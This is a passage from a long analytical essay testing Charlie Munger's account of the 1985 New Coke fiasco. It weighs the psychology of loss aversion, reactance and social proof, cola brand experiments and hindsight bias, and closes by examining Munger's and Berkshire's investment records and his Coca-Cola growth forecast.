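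Classic outsold both New Coke and Pepsi by a wide margin before the end of the year, while New Coke fell to about 3 percent of the market. Coca-Cola renamed New Coke Coke II in 1990 and dropped it in 2002. History calls the affair a financial success for the company. This is hard to establish because Cherry Coke came out at almost the same time, and later studies credited it with the sales rise that the company attributed to Classic, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan.

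The company's version has softened too. Its website quotes Goizueta telling employees on New Coke's tenth anniversary, in 1995, that it was an example of "taking intelligent risks". Mother Jones quotes him telling them at the same anniversary that it was "a blunder and a disaster, and it will forever be".

### Was the trademark nearly destroyed?

The sales figures do not support Munger's claim that the change nearly destroyed the trademark. The worst national result in the record is flat sales over a holiday weekend, although an analyst told the Times that sales were poor in the South. Pepsi won few lasting converts. People were angry about the change because they valued the name "Coca-Cola" so highly, which suggests that the trademark was still strong.

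A more cautious version of Munger's claim is that Coca-Cola would have suffered severe damage if it had held out for another year. This may be true, because its surveys were getting worse and its bottlers were close to revolt. But nothing forced it to hold out. The formula was still in the vault, the factories were running, and Classic could reach some stores within weeks. Goizueta had presented the decision as final, but it was fairly easy to reverse, which limited the damage more than any insight into psychology did.

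Munger believed Pepsi was weeks away from selling a copy of old Coke, but the Times' report on the reversal, Time's long reconstruction of it, and Mother Jones don't mention one. Selling a copy would have been strange for a company that had spent a decade advertising that its own flavor was better. On the day of the reversal, a Pepsi spokesman still described old Coke as having lost to Pepsi "in millions of taste tests".

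Munger may have heard the story privately through Berkshire's stake in Coca-Cola, and companies do prepare plans that they never use or publish. But without a document or a named witness, the story is very weak evidence. His argument is somewhat weaker without it, because Pepsi's supposed plan was the closest he had to evidence that a competitor would copy the flavor.

### Why people were angry

In his 2005 book *Blink*, Malcolm Gladwell put much of the blame on the taste tests. In a sip test, people tend to favor the sweeter drink, but they may find it cloying by the end of a can. Carol Dollard, who had worked in product development for Pepsi, told him that she had often seen sip tests and home tests give opposite results. If this explains New Coke, people should have turned against it after drinking it for a while.

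The evidence is mostly against Gladwell's explanation. Mother Jones says that company surveys of people who had finished whole cans matched the sip tests. Some critics, including the television commentator Andy Rooney, condemned the drink before trying it. Time reports that Gay Mullins, the Seattle retiree who became the most famous protester, preferred New Coke in two blind tests. Gladwell's point may still help explain why so few people kept buying New Coke once they had a choice. When the company relaunched it as Coke II in Spokane, Washington, its share reached 4 percent and then fell to 2.3 percent. But the drink had a terrible reputation by then, so taste may not have been the reason.

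Munger's explanation, deprival, fits the complaints better. Carlton Curtis, who ran the company's corporate communications, came to realize that people were more upset about losing the old drink than about the taste of the new one. People hoarded the old Coke, and a Beverly Hills wine merchant sold 500 cases of it at nearly triple the normal price.

Coca-Cola had made two earlier changes without a revolt. When it introduced a 10-ounce bottle in the 1950s, people complained that the drink tasted different, but a bottler who had been through it pointed out to Time that the old 6½-ounce bottle had stayed on sale. From 1980, the company also let bottlers replace cane sugar with corn syrup. By 1985 most had switched entirely, and hardly anyone protested. People had put up with a new product sold beside the old one and a changed ingredient they did not notice.

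The psychologist Robert Cialdini similarly explains the anger through scarcity, which makes things more attractive, and reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away. Mullins's complaint about losing his "freedom of choice" closely matches the theory. Unlike deprival, reactance requires someone to impose the loss. If a fire had destroyed the only copy of the formula, people would still have felt deprived, but they would have had nobody to defy. Both deprival and reactance were present in 1985, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

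Cialdini also uses scarcity to explain the labeled tests. Nobody could buy the new formula during the research, so he argues that tasters who knew which drink was which favored it more. After April, old Coke was the scarce one. If he is right, the executives were reassured by a result that should have warned them. But tasters might instead have trusted Coca-Cola to improve its own drink, which would produce the same six-point rise.

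The surveys began well and then turned against New Coke, perhaps partly because old Coke was still on many shelves in May and customers felt the loss only when it ran out. Social influence is the other likely reason. Keough overheard someone at his country club say that he liked New Coke but would be "damned" if he let the company know. Goizueta said that even employees who liked it were afraid to say so. These anecdotes come from executives who had an interest in believing that their drink was secretly popular, but they match what the focus groups had shown before the launch, when the company had no failure to excuse.

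Mother Jones also discusses regional identity and organized protest. Oliver thought some Southerners saw the change as a Southern company surrendering to its Northern rival, and sales were weak in the South. But protesters also organized in Seattle, San Francisco and Michigan, and bottlers from other countries, who had no stake in that regional rivalry, did not want New Coke either.

Mullins's group, the Old Cola Drinkers of America, claimed 100,000 members. He had hoped one of the cola companies would buy him out, and after the reversal he asked Coca-Cola for $200,000 for an endorsement. He was good at getting into newspapers, so he could have made the revolt larger without having started it. Dyson's reports were already bad by May 28, when Mullins founded the group.

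Most likely, losing the old drink angered a minority, and social influence spread their anger to people who would otherwise not have cared. Pepsi and the press helped spread it. Sweetness probably mattered least during those 79 days, whatever its effect on later sales.

### Ignorance, bad weighting or constraint

Keough's statements afterwards are the best evidence for Munger's view that the executives did not understand psychology. He said the passion for the original "just flat caught us by surprise", and he called it a mystery that nobody could measure any more than love or patriotism. But an executive explaining an embarrassing defeat has good reason to call that passion unmeasurable, and his company had measured part of it by asking people whether a change would upset them. Roughly one Coke drinker in nine had said yes.

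The executives therefore knew that customers resent losing something they love. They estimated how many would resent it, judged the number acceptable, and went ahead. Their estimate may have been about right for people deciding alone. Their bad mistake was to treat each of those people as a separate lost sale, even though people like them had changed others' minds in the focus groups. The company eventually concluded that it had underestimated the alienated minority's reaction.

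Coca-Cola could have worked around these constraints. Bottlers did object to extra products, and secrecy did make some questions awkward. But once the company had to sell two colas, it found a way within weeks, and the bottlers themselves were asking for it. It could also have withdrawn old Coke from a single city first, as it later confined Coke II to Spokane. That would have alerted Pepsi, but surprise mattered much less than knowing how people would behave when the old drink was gone.

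So the executives' main failure was in how they weighed the evidence, and both Goizueta's experience and the research conventions of the time encouraged it. They underused the idea of social proof, which is as elementary as deprival and was already on Munger's list. Together, the two ideas explain the summer of 1985 better than deprival alone, which makes New Coke a more convincing example of causes combining than Munger's own diagnosis suggested. The mistake is also harder to fix with a psychology course, because the executives had already seen social proof at work in their own focus groups and decided that it didn't count.

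## Could elementary psychology have predicted the backlash?

Munger's first premise was that elementary psychology implied great harm from a large, sudden change of flavor, whatever the taste tests showed. By April 1985 psychologists had published most of the ideas behind this premise, but almost nothing a company could use to predict how big the reaction would be. The executives' decision depended on its size.

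### What an executive could have read by April 1985

The idea that best fits New Coke is reactance, which the American psychologist Jack Brehm set out in a 1966 book. Brehm argued that the urge to recover a lost freedom makes the lost option more attractive. In an experiment he ran with colleagues around that time, students rated some records and expected to choose one as a gift. The researchers then announced that one record would not be available, and the students who lost that option tended to rate it higher than before.

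Marketing researchers had already tested reactance on a household product. When Miami banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and two colleagues compared homemakers there with homemakers in Tampa, which had no ban. The Miami group thought more highly of phosphate detergents. Some Miami families hoarded the detergent or drove to other counties to stock up, much as people later hoarded old Coke. The study appeared in 1973 in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which Coca-Cola's researchers had good reason to read. Robert Cialdini described it again in his popular 1984 book, *Influence*. Munger admired the book so much that he told his 1995 audience they would all get a copy.

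Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces, some of them once and others up to 25 times. People gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Many Americans had been drinking Coke since childhood, so the effect favored the old flavor over any new one.

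The other two ideas were newer. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that losses weigh more than equal gains. Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened* illustrates loss aversion with a bet that offers an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. The bet is worth $2.50 on average, yet it often feels unfavorable. If losses count double, its value becomes (0.5 × 20) − (0.5 × 2 × 15) = −5, which would explain why people turn it down.

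In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler applied the theory to consumers and named the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for giving up something they own than they would pay to get it. One of his examples was a man who bought wine for about $5 a bottle and later refused to sell it back for $100 a bottle, although he had never paid more than $35 for one.

An executive who knew these ideas could have predicted that some customers would value old Coke more once it was gone, and seen that a blind taste test does not measure this. That supports a modest version of Munger's premise, but not his complaint about the executives' education. Goizueta graduated from Yale in 1953, 13 years before Brehm's book, so his professors could not have taught him any of the four ideas. Munger himself said he came across *Influence* "fairly late in life".

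### The missing number

Suppose a customer values the improvement in taste at 3 and the loss of the familiar drink at 2, in the same units, and that losses count double. The change is then worth 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, so the customer is worse off. For a second customer who values the loss of the familiar drink at only 1, the change is worth 3 − (2 × 1) = +1, so that customer is better off. The two customers are equally loss averse and differ only in the size of their loss.

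Prospect theory therefore predicts an unhappy customer only after someone has estimated the loss. Coca-Cola's taste tests gave some information about the gain, but nothing in the 1979 paper could supply the size of the loss. Kahneman and Tversky had not yet put a number on loss aversion either, and published their well-known estimate of 2.25 in 1992.

Customers also differ, so an average can hide strong opposition from a minority. For example, everyone might gain 3 in taste, while the familiarity loss is 1 for 80 percent of customers, 2 for another 10 percent and 5 for the last 10 percent. If losses count double, the first group ends up at +1, the second at −1 and the third at −7, and the average is zero. Loss aversion cannot predict whether a company with these customers would see a contented majority or a summer of protest, because that depends on whether the angriest tenth persuade anyone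 else.

Unhappy customers may also keep buying. Someone who rates New Coke at −1 compared with old Coke may still prefer it to Pepsi, and once old Coke is gone, sales depend on how New Coke compares with Pepsi. This may be why Pepsi won few lasting converts while the hotline was taking 1,500 calls a day.

Munger's own idea of deprival is even less help in predicting the size of a backlash. He illustrated it with his "lovely, harmless dog", which would bite only if someone took something out of its mouth. He also described a long feud between neighbors that started when one of them planted a three-foot pine tree, cutting the other's 180-degree view of the harbor to 179¾ degrees. If losing about a seventh of one percent of a view can start a feud, a company can't use the theory to tell which changes are safe.

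### What the cola experiments measured

Kaswell (2011) describes a 1948 experiment in which N. H. Pronko and J. W. Bowles gave 156 students in an elementary psychology course three brands of cola in glasses marked X, Y and Z and asked them to name each brand. The students did no better than chance, which suggested that they were naming the brands they knew best. In 1964 Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl reported a similar result with beer in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. Drinkers did not favor their usual brand in a blind test, but rated it higher when they could see the label.

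The executives could have known about both studies, but not about the better-known cola experiments, which came much later. Those experiments do test Munger's view that much of the enjoyment comes from the brand.

Samuel McClure and colleagues published the most famous one in 2004. *Your favorite taste or your favorite brand* (Goldstein, 2005) reproduces the abstract, which begins by noting that Coke and Pepsi are "nearly identical in chemical composition", yet people have strong preferences between them. The researchers tested 67 volunteers, according to Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain*. When the volunteers did not know which drink was which, their preferences split evenly.

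The researchers then offered people two cups of Coke, only one of which was labeled. People chose the labeled cup 73 percent of the time, according to Kelly Lowenberg's report on a talk McClure gave at Stanford. The same test with Pepsi produced no significant effect. Because both cups held the same drink, the preference for the labeled Coke must have come from the label.

McClure's team also scanned people's brains as they drank. Without brand information, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in reward, was more active when people drank the cola they preferred. When people knew they were drinking Coke, the hippocampus, which helps recall memories, and an area involved in self-control became more active. The team concluded that taste and cultural information work through separate systems. The scans are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it, because each of these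 areas has many functions.

Koenigs and Tranel (2008), in *Prefrontal cortex damage abolishes brand-cued changes in cola preference*, compared patients who had damage to the ventromedial area with healthy adults and with patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. All three groups preferred Pepsi in a blind test. When the researchers added brand information, the two comparison groups shifted toward Coke, but the patients with ventromedial damage still preferred Pepsi. This is stronger evidence than a scan, because the brand effect was absent in people with damage to that particular area.

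In *Does Taste Matter?* (2013), Simone Kühn and Jürgen Gallinat looked for the same effect in Germany. They mixed equal parts of Coke, Pepsi and a supermarket cola, and gave 15 people 96 one-milliliter sips of the mixture. Before each sip, participants saw a picture that falsely identified it as Coke, Pepsi, the supermarket brand or an invented "T-Cola". They liked the mixture significantly more when they expected either famous brand, but rated "Coke" and "Pepsi" about the same. Afterwards, some described strong preferences among the identical drinks. The experiment had no blind condition and very few participants, so it is weak evidence against McClure's finding that only Coke's label matters.

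Less formal tests gave similar results. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* surveyed 100 cola drinkers, and only two named New Coke as their favorite. New Coke then narrowly won a blind tasting among the same people, many of whom were angry to learn that they had picked a rival to their usual brand. Consumer NZ's *Pepsi beats Coke in blind taste test* (2024) reports on a small sample of 11 staff members. Nine of them named a Coca-Cola drink as their favorite, but the panel ranked Pepsi first of nine colas.

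These experiments help explain why Coke outsold a drink that often beat it in blind tests, but they don't show that people would reject a new flavor sold under the Coke name. New Coke kept the name, and Coca-Cola's own tasters liked the new formula better when they knew which drink it was. If people preferred Coke mainly because of its name, they should have liked New Coke too.

Munger's argument depends on the further claim that decades of advertising had also attached people to the old flavor. That is plausible, but none of these researchers took a familiar flavor away from anyone. An experiment could give regular Coke drinkers both formulas, correctly labeled, and tell only half of them that the old one was about to disappear. If that half rated the old formula higher than the other half did, the threatened loss would be the likely reason.

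### How well the ideas have held up

Kahneman called loss aversion "our most useful contribution to the study of decision making", as Social Science Space notes. Researchers still find loss aversion on average, but disagree about how strong and how general it is.

The largest review, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), supports the traditional view. It collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Two earlier reviews, which the blog Healthcare Economist (2024) compares with this one, found lower figures. Neumann and Böckenholt got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands, the closest of these subjects to cola. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies of financial gambles.

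Yechiam and Zeif then reanalyzed Brown's data. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that they found a loss aversion coefficient of only 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size, in no particular order. That is too close to 1 to show loss aversion.

The disagreement matters even in the simple example of a taste gain of 3 and a familiarity loss of 2:

| Review or study | Loss aversion | Value of the change |
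|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | −1.50 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −0.91 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, enhanced model | 1.73 | −0.46 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, base model | 1.49 | +0.02 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | +0.38 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | +0.86 |

Whether this customer would be pleased depends on whether the value is above or below 1.5, and one of the two estimates from brand choice is above it while the other is below. Someone using today's research would still not know which outcome to expect.

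The amount of loss aversion an experiment finds depends partly on its design. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* reports four experiments that varied the range of gains and losses on offer. People were more sensitive to losses when the losses covered a smaller range than the gains, and less sensitive when the losses covered a larger range. With equal ranges, loss aversion was very weak. The researchers think people judge an amount by ranking it against others they remember, so a $10 loss feels large to someone who has seen only smaller ones. If that is right, the change of formula may have felt enormous partly because Coke had rarely disappointed its customers before.

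The amount at stake matters too. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, describes five studies with 2,001 participants in which Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts when they presented equal gains and losses in random order. A can of cola is a small purchase, but someone who expected to drink Coke for life was losing more than the price of a can. Experiments with money may be a poor guide to that kind of loss.

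Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, points out that the endowment effect has rival explanations, including inertia: people may keep what they have because they can't be bothered to trade. In the New Coke case, inertia is a poor explanation for the people who hoarded old Coke or phoned the company, because both took effort. It better fits the millions who kept buying whatever was in the can.

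Reactance and mere exposure have held up reasonably well. In 1989 Robert Bornstein reviewed more than 200 experiments on mere exposure and found a reliable, moderate effect. Later researchers found that liking can fall again after many repetitions.

One of Munger's stories about social proof has held up much worse. He told his 1995 audience that 50, 60 or 70 people "sort of sat and did nothing" while a killer slowly murdered Kitty Genovese. The story comes from a 1964 *New York Times* report about an attack in Queens, which gave a lower figure of 38 witnesses. In 2007 Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins reported that the evidence did not support the story. Most of the neighbors could not have seen the whole attack, which ended inside a building, and one woman came out and held Genovese as she was dying. In 2016 the *Times* acknowledged that its report had exaggerated the number of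 witnesses.

Social proof doesn't depend on the Genovese story. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them ignored it. Munger also said that social proof explained only part of the Genovese case. Still, his list of standard errors includes giving too much weight to vivid evidence, an error he seems to have made here.

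### Judging the case after the outcome

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge the chances of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won, and they judged from the passage that a British victory had been about 57 percent likely. In a second experiment he asked people to answer as if they had not known the result, but knowing it still raised their estimates of the reported outcome. This effect is called hindsight bias, and people seldom notice it in themselves.

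Munger spoke about New Coke ten years after the backlash. He asked, "How can you not understand deprival super-reaction syndrome?" but did not say that he had predicted the backlash himself. A written forecast from early 1985, even by a bright sophomore, would be much better evidence that elementary psychology could have predicted it.

Munger also chose New Coke as his case because it had failed. The same elementary ideas about association made the old-timers' fears about diet Coke reasonable, but diet Coke succeeded, so nobody cites it to show that executives should have listened to the old-timers.

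Other elementary ideas predicted that customers would get used to New Coke. The mere exposure effect implies that people like a new flavor more each time they drink it. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance implies that customers who keep buying a drink tend to decide they like it. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues reported that lottery winners were not much happier than other people, one of several findings that suggest people adapt to big changes.

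A student could also have used Munger's own list to argue plausibly that New Coke would succeed. Munger said that people drink more Coke when it is always within reach, and after April 1985 the Coke within reach was New Coke. He attributed most of advertising's power to association, which should have helped any drink called Coke. His list also included people's tendency to resolve dissonance.

To choose between the two essays, the student would need to know which tendencies were stronger. Munger complained in 1996 that psychologists had neglected this question of how several tendencies act together. If he was right, the elementary psychology of 1985 could not have shown which essay was correct, and his complaint about the executives is weaker.

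### Reformulations that met less protest

Coca-Cola had changed its formula several times before 1985, and none of those changes became a famous marketing disaster. Asa Candler, who took over the business around 1890, altered the ingredients, and the company removed the last of the cocaine in 1903. It later cut the caffeine as part of a legal settlement. In 1935 it replaced glycerin made from beef fat with a vegetable version so that a rabbi could certify the drink as kosher.

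The switch from cane sugar to corn syrup is the most useful comparison because it affected the same drink just before New Coke. Hardly anyone protested until they heard about it. When old Coke returned in July 1985, the sugar industry bought a full-page advertisement attacking the use of corn syrup. Gay Mullins, the protest leader, later complained that Classic made him sick and blamed the corn syrup. Most bottlers already used it before his campaign began, so knowing about the change probably mattered more to him than tasting it.

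Coke Zero shows that customers can also accept a change they know about. In 2017 Coca-Cola renamed the drink Coca-Cola Zero Sugar in the United States and adjusted its formula, although sales were already rising. Some fans complained loudly and compared the change to New Coke. The company reformulated it again in 2021. By 2024 the drink was the country's seventh-best-selling soda and had gained more market share since its 2005 launch than any other soda.

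Munger could fairly point out that he warned about a "huge and sudden" change in the flavor of a dominant drink. Corn syrup barely changed the taste, and Duane Stanford of the trade publication *Beverage Digest* thought the 2017 version of Coke Zero was very similar to the old one. But in the one case that caused a revolt, New Coke, the company made a large change to its main product, announced it loudly, and withdrew the original. Nobody can tell from that case how much each of these contributed or how large a change has to be before it becomes dangerous.

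The comparison also has a selection problem, because reformulations that nobody noticed rarely leave a record. A proper test would start with every reformulation of a major product over some period, classify each one before looking at the result, and count the backlashes.

Some invented numbers show why the count matters. Suppose companies make 100 reformulations and five of them cause a revolt. One model predicts backlash every time, another never does, and a third predicts it only for large, public changes that remove the original. Suppose the third model flags 15 of the 100 and catches four of the five revolts:

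| Model | Revolts caught | False alarms | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts backlash | 5 of 5 | 95 | 5 of 100 |
| Never predicts backlash | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95 of 100 |
| Predicts it for 15 changes | 4 of 5 | 11 | 88 of 100 |

The first model is wrong 95 percent of the time, but it will look perfect to anyone who checks it only against famous failures. The second is right most often but useless as a warning. The third is somewhat less accurate than the second, but 27 percent of the changes it flags (4 in 15) cause a revolt, compared with 5 percent of all changes. Munger's psychology would be valuable if it worked like the third model. New Coke alone cannot show whether it works like the third or the first, because both would have predicted the backlash.

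### Whether a modest probability was enough

Munger's best reply is that the executives did not need an accurate forecast. Even a modest chance of a revolt should have made them careful, because the possible damage was huge and a cautious launch could have avoided it.

The reply works well if a trial costs little enough compared with a revolt. Suppose a trial in one city, with old Coke withdrawn there, costs $20 million and a national revolt costs $500 million. If the trial would reliably prevent the revolt, it is worth running whenever the chance of a revolt is above 20/500, or 4 percent. In the invented numbers above, 5 percent of all reformulations cause a revolt, so even a company that used the model that always predicts backlash, and therefore ran a trial every time, would save money on average.

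If a revolt costs only $100 million, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Testing every reformulation would then waste money, but the 15 flagged changes would still be worth testing. Psychology is useful in this middle range because it helps a company choose which changes to test. If the trial would prevent only half of revolts, the threshold rises to 40 percent, and even the flagged changes are no longer worth testing.

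For New Coke, the case for a trial looks strong. The executives had warnings from the survey and focus groups, and they were about to make a large, public change to their most important product. An estimate below 4 percent for the chance of serious trouble would have been hard to defend. A trial would also have measured how much customers minded losing the old drink, which the theory didn't specify.

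The damage was smaller than Munger believed, which weakens his reply. It doesn't refute it, because a trial would also have cost little compared with changing the whole country's supply.

The reply is better support for Munger's general method than for his diagnosis. It combines psychology with elementary probability, as he wanted people to do. But it supports testing New Coke, whereas he had called any huge and sudden flavor change foolish for a drink that dominated its market. It also does not show that a sophomore could have predicted the fiasco.

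A company also cannot take the same precaution against every tendency on a list of 24 psychological tendencies. A hundred $20 million trials would cost $2 billion. Someone still has to decide which modest risks deserve a test, and no one could have done that with the theories available in 1985 without estimates from people who knew the business.

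## Do Munger's own results show that his method works?

Many readers accept the latticework because Munger became a billionaire. His investment results are better evidence than the single New Coke anecdote because they cover decades of decisions. The results were excellent, but they do not show how he made those decisions, and the most famous part of the record belongs to a company that Buffett ran.

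### The two records

Munger managed his own investment partnership from 1962 to 1975. Buffett published its results in a 1984 article for Columbia Business School, "The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville". The partnership gained 19.8 percent a year, while the Dow Jones index of large American companies gained 5.0 percent. After Munger took his share as manager, his investors earned 13.7 percent a year.

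Munger held very few stocks, so his returns varied widely. The partnership lost 31.9 percent in 1973 and 31.5 percent in 1974, a combined loss of 53 percent. The Dow lost 33 percent over the same two years. The partnership then gained 73.2 percent in 1975. If Munger had closed it before the 1975 gain, its average annual return would have been 16.5 percent, and his investors would have earned about 10 percent a year.

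Berkshire's record is much longer. According to Berkshire Hathaway's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its shares gained 19.7 percent a year from 1965 to 2025, against 10.5 percent for the S&P 500 index with dividends. A dollar grew to about $61,000 in Berkshire and $462 in the index. Munger became vice chairman in 1978, and the yearly figures work out to these averages:

| Period | Berkshire | S&P 500 |
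|---|---|---|
| 1965–1977 | 20.0% | 4.5% |
| 1978–2005 | 26.0% | 13.1% |
| 2006–2025 | 11.3% | 11.0% |

Berkshire's lead over the index was largest before Munger became vice chairman, and it has almost vanished in the last 20 years. Munger may still have made a difference, because he had advised Buffett informally since the 1960s and large sums are harder to invest well than small ones. But Berkshire's famous total gain mostly reflects decisions from more than 20 years ago.

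### What kind of stocks produced the returns

In *Buffett's Alpha* (2018), Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen studied Berkshire's returns from October 1976 to March 2017. They first calculated its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above Treasury bills divided by its volatility. Berkshire beat Treasury bills by 18.6 percentage points a year with a volatility of 23.5 percent, so its ratio was 18.6 / 23.5 = 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the market. Berkshire's ratio was the highest of the 1,111 American stocks with at least 40 years of history, although it is lower than many investors would guess.

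Part of the fortune therefore came from leverage, or investing borrowed money along with one's own. Berkshire held about $1.70 of assets for each dollar of shareholders' money. Much of the other 70 cents came from insurance customers, who pay premiums long before the company pays claims. This money cost Berkshire about 1.7 percent a year, roughly three points less than the government paid on Treasury bills. Leverage alone would not have produced the fortune, since an investor who used the same leverage on the whole market would have beaten Treasury bills by only 12.7 points.

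The researchers then ran a factor regression, which tests how much of a return comes from owning certain kinds of stock. Theirs had this form:

Return above Treasury bills = α + b₁(market) + b₂(size) + b₃(value) + b₄(momentum) + b₅(safety) + b₆(quality) + error

Each factor except the market is the return from buying one kind of stock and betting against the opposite kind. The stocks bought are cheap ones for the value factor, ones that move less than the market for the safety factor, and those of profitable, stable, growing companies for the quality factor. The regression finds the values of b that best match the monthly returns. For Berkshire's publicly traded stocks, b for quality was 0.37, so in a month when high-quality companies beat low-quality ones by one percentage point, those stocks tended to gain an extra 0.37 points. Alpha (α) is the average return that the factors don't explain,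 and people often treat it as a measure of skill.

| Factors in the regression | Alpha of Berkshire's own shares | Alpha of the public stocks it held |
|---|---|---|
| Market only | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| Size, value and momentum added | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| Safety added | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Quality added | 5.4% | 0.3% |

Cheapness, safety and quality account for nearly all of the public stocks' alpha. Berkshire's own shares have an unexplained alpha of 5.4 percent, which is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about −1 to 12 percent, so a large unexplained advantage is still possible.

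Frazzini and colleagues also built portfolios with the same characteristics as Berkshire's, and these did as well as Berkshire or better. The researchers worked at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that the paper discloses may use similar techniques. Their imitation of Berkshire's shares needed about five-to-one leverage, and its returns did not include trading costs. A simpler imitation of Berkshire's public stock holdings, without borrowing or bets against other stocks, beat Treasury bills by 8.6 percentage points a year, while the actual holdings beat them by 12.0. Copying the style was apparently harder than the headline result suggests.

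### Whether choosing early was the skill

But Buffett and Munger bought such stocks decades before anyone published the research, as Frazzini and colleagues accept. Academics published the safety factor in 2014 and the quality factor in 2018, about half a century after Buffett settled on his principles. He also stuck to them when they looked wrong. Between June 1998 and February 2000, Berkshire's shares lost 44 percent while the market gained 32 percent, and many fund managers would have lost their jobs over results like these.

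The reply is right that explaining a return afterwards is much easier than earning it. But the skill it describes, buying stocks for less than they are worth, is not the latticework. Benjamin Graham and David Dodd had explained how to do it in *Security Analysis*, a 1934 investing textbook, and Buffett had studied under both men.

Munger deserves more credit for the preference for quality. In *Warren Buffett's 2023 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett recalled that Munger told him in 1965 that buying control of Berkshire, then a struggling textile maker, had been a dumb decision. Munger advised him to buy wonderful businesses at fair prices instead of fair businesses at wonderful prices. In the regression, adding quality lowers the public stocks' alpha by 2.7 points a year, which is a rough measure of what that preference was worth. The advice was valuable, but it was one idea about business, whereas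 Munger's method uses 90 ideas from a dozen subjects.

A regression also describes only what an investor bought. An investor who worked through a checklist of models and one with an unexplained feel for good companies would get identical results if they bought the same stocks on the same days.

### Luck and the other winners

Buffett's 1984 article answered economists who thought that investors like him were just lucky. He imagined 225 million Americans flipping coins every morning, where anyone who called a flip wrong dropped out. After 20 days about 215 people would be left, and he said some of them would be writing books about their technique.

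Luck is a poor explanation for Berkshire's returns. In a regression on the market alone, Berkshire's alpha is about four times its standard error. A stock with no real advantage would reach that ratio by chance about once in 33,000 tries, so the chance that at least one of 1,111 long-lived stocks would do so is around 3 percent. Stock returns are less orderly than this calculation assumes, but the 3 percent figure would have to be far too low for luck to be a likely explanation.

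Buffett also pointed out that many of the winners shared an intellectual background. He listed nine records, including Munger's, from investors and pension funds that looked for gaps between a company's price and its value. He said he had identified the investors as superior years earlier. Frazzini and colleagues note that choosing successful investors after the fact and assigning them to a school can bias the result, and readers have only Buffett's word for when he chose them.

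Even if the list is fair, it is weak evidence for the latticework. Walter Schloss never went to college, looked up companies' numbers in manuals, and owned more than 100 stocks at a time. In the 14 years of Munger's partnership, Schloss's partnership gained about 14.5 percent a year and never lost more than 9 percent in a year. Munger gained about five points more a year but had much larger losses. Rick Guerin, a former IBM salesman and a friend of Munger's, gained 32.9 percent a year over 19 years. Buffett thought people grasped the value approach at once or never, and that neither IQ nor academic training seemed to matter.

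Survivorship bias is also a bigger problem when judging Munger's method than when judging his returns. Databases keep the prices of failed companies, so researchers can compare Berkshire with stocks that did badly. But nobody keeps a list of people who learned the main ideas of many subjects and then invested badly. Without one, researchers can't tell from Munger's success whether broad learning improves the odds of investing well.

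### Who deserves the credit

Munger thought people gave him too much credit for Berkshire. He wrote in the *Almanack* that if he had never lived, "the Buffett record would still be pretty much what it is", though he allowed that Buffett had "a touch of brain block" after making so much money using Graham's methods. Buffett gave Munger more credit, calling him the "architect" of Berkshire and himself the "general contractor", as Mollman (2024) reports in *‘Part older brother, part loving father’*.

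Both men were being generous to a friend, so the truth probably lies between their accounts. If Munger was right, Berkshire's returns support the latticework only to the extent that Buffett used it too. If Buffett was right, the returns are evidence of Munger's good judgment, but Munger could still have been wrong about where that judgment came from, since experts often have limited insight into how they reach their conclusions. His patience, legal training, brilliant partner and access to other people's money at low cost may also have contributed to his results.

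The partnership's results are the record most clearly Munger's own, but they came before he had finished building the system he later taught. He closed the partnership nine years before Cialdini published *Influence*, the psychology book Munger admired so much. He may already have been using a rougher version of the system, drawn largely from personal experience. If so, the results are at least as much evidence for the value of experience as for the value of textbook ideas.

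### The forecast for 2034

Munger's Coca-Cola puzzle allows a more direct check because it had a deadline. The real company's value had to grow by 7.6 percent a year, which Munger rounded to 8, to get from $125 billion in 1996 to $2 trillion in 2034. Servings had to grow by 6 percent a year, which he called consistent with much past experience. He clearly thought both rates were realistic, though he did not promise either.

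According to Coca-Cola (2026), investors other than its directors and executives held $300.6 billion worth of its shares, nearly the whole company, on June 27, 2025. The company sells about 2.2 billion servings a day, or 800 billion a year, including water, juice and coffee. Munger's figures imply about 320 billion servings in 1996.

| | Yearly growth needed from 1996 | Actual growth to 2025 | Growth needed from 2025 to 2034 |
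|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 7.6% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Servings | 6% | 3.2% | 15% |

On Munger's path, the company would have been worth a little over $1 trillion by mid-2025. It was worth less than a third of that, and it will almost certainly miss the target. Buybacks made the value of each share grow slightly faster than the table shows, but not nearly enough to change the result.

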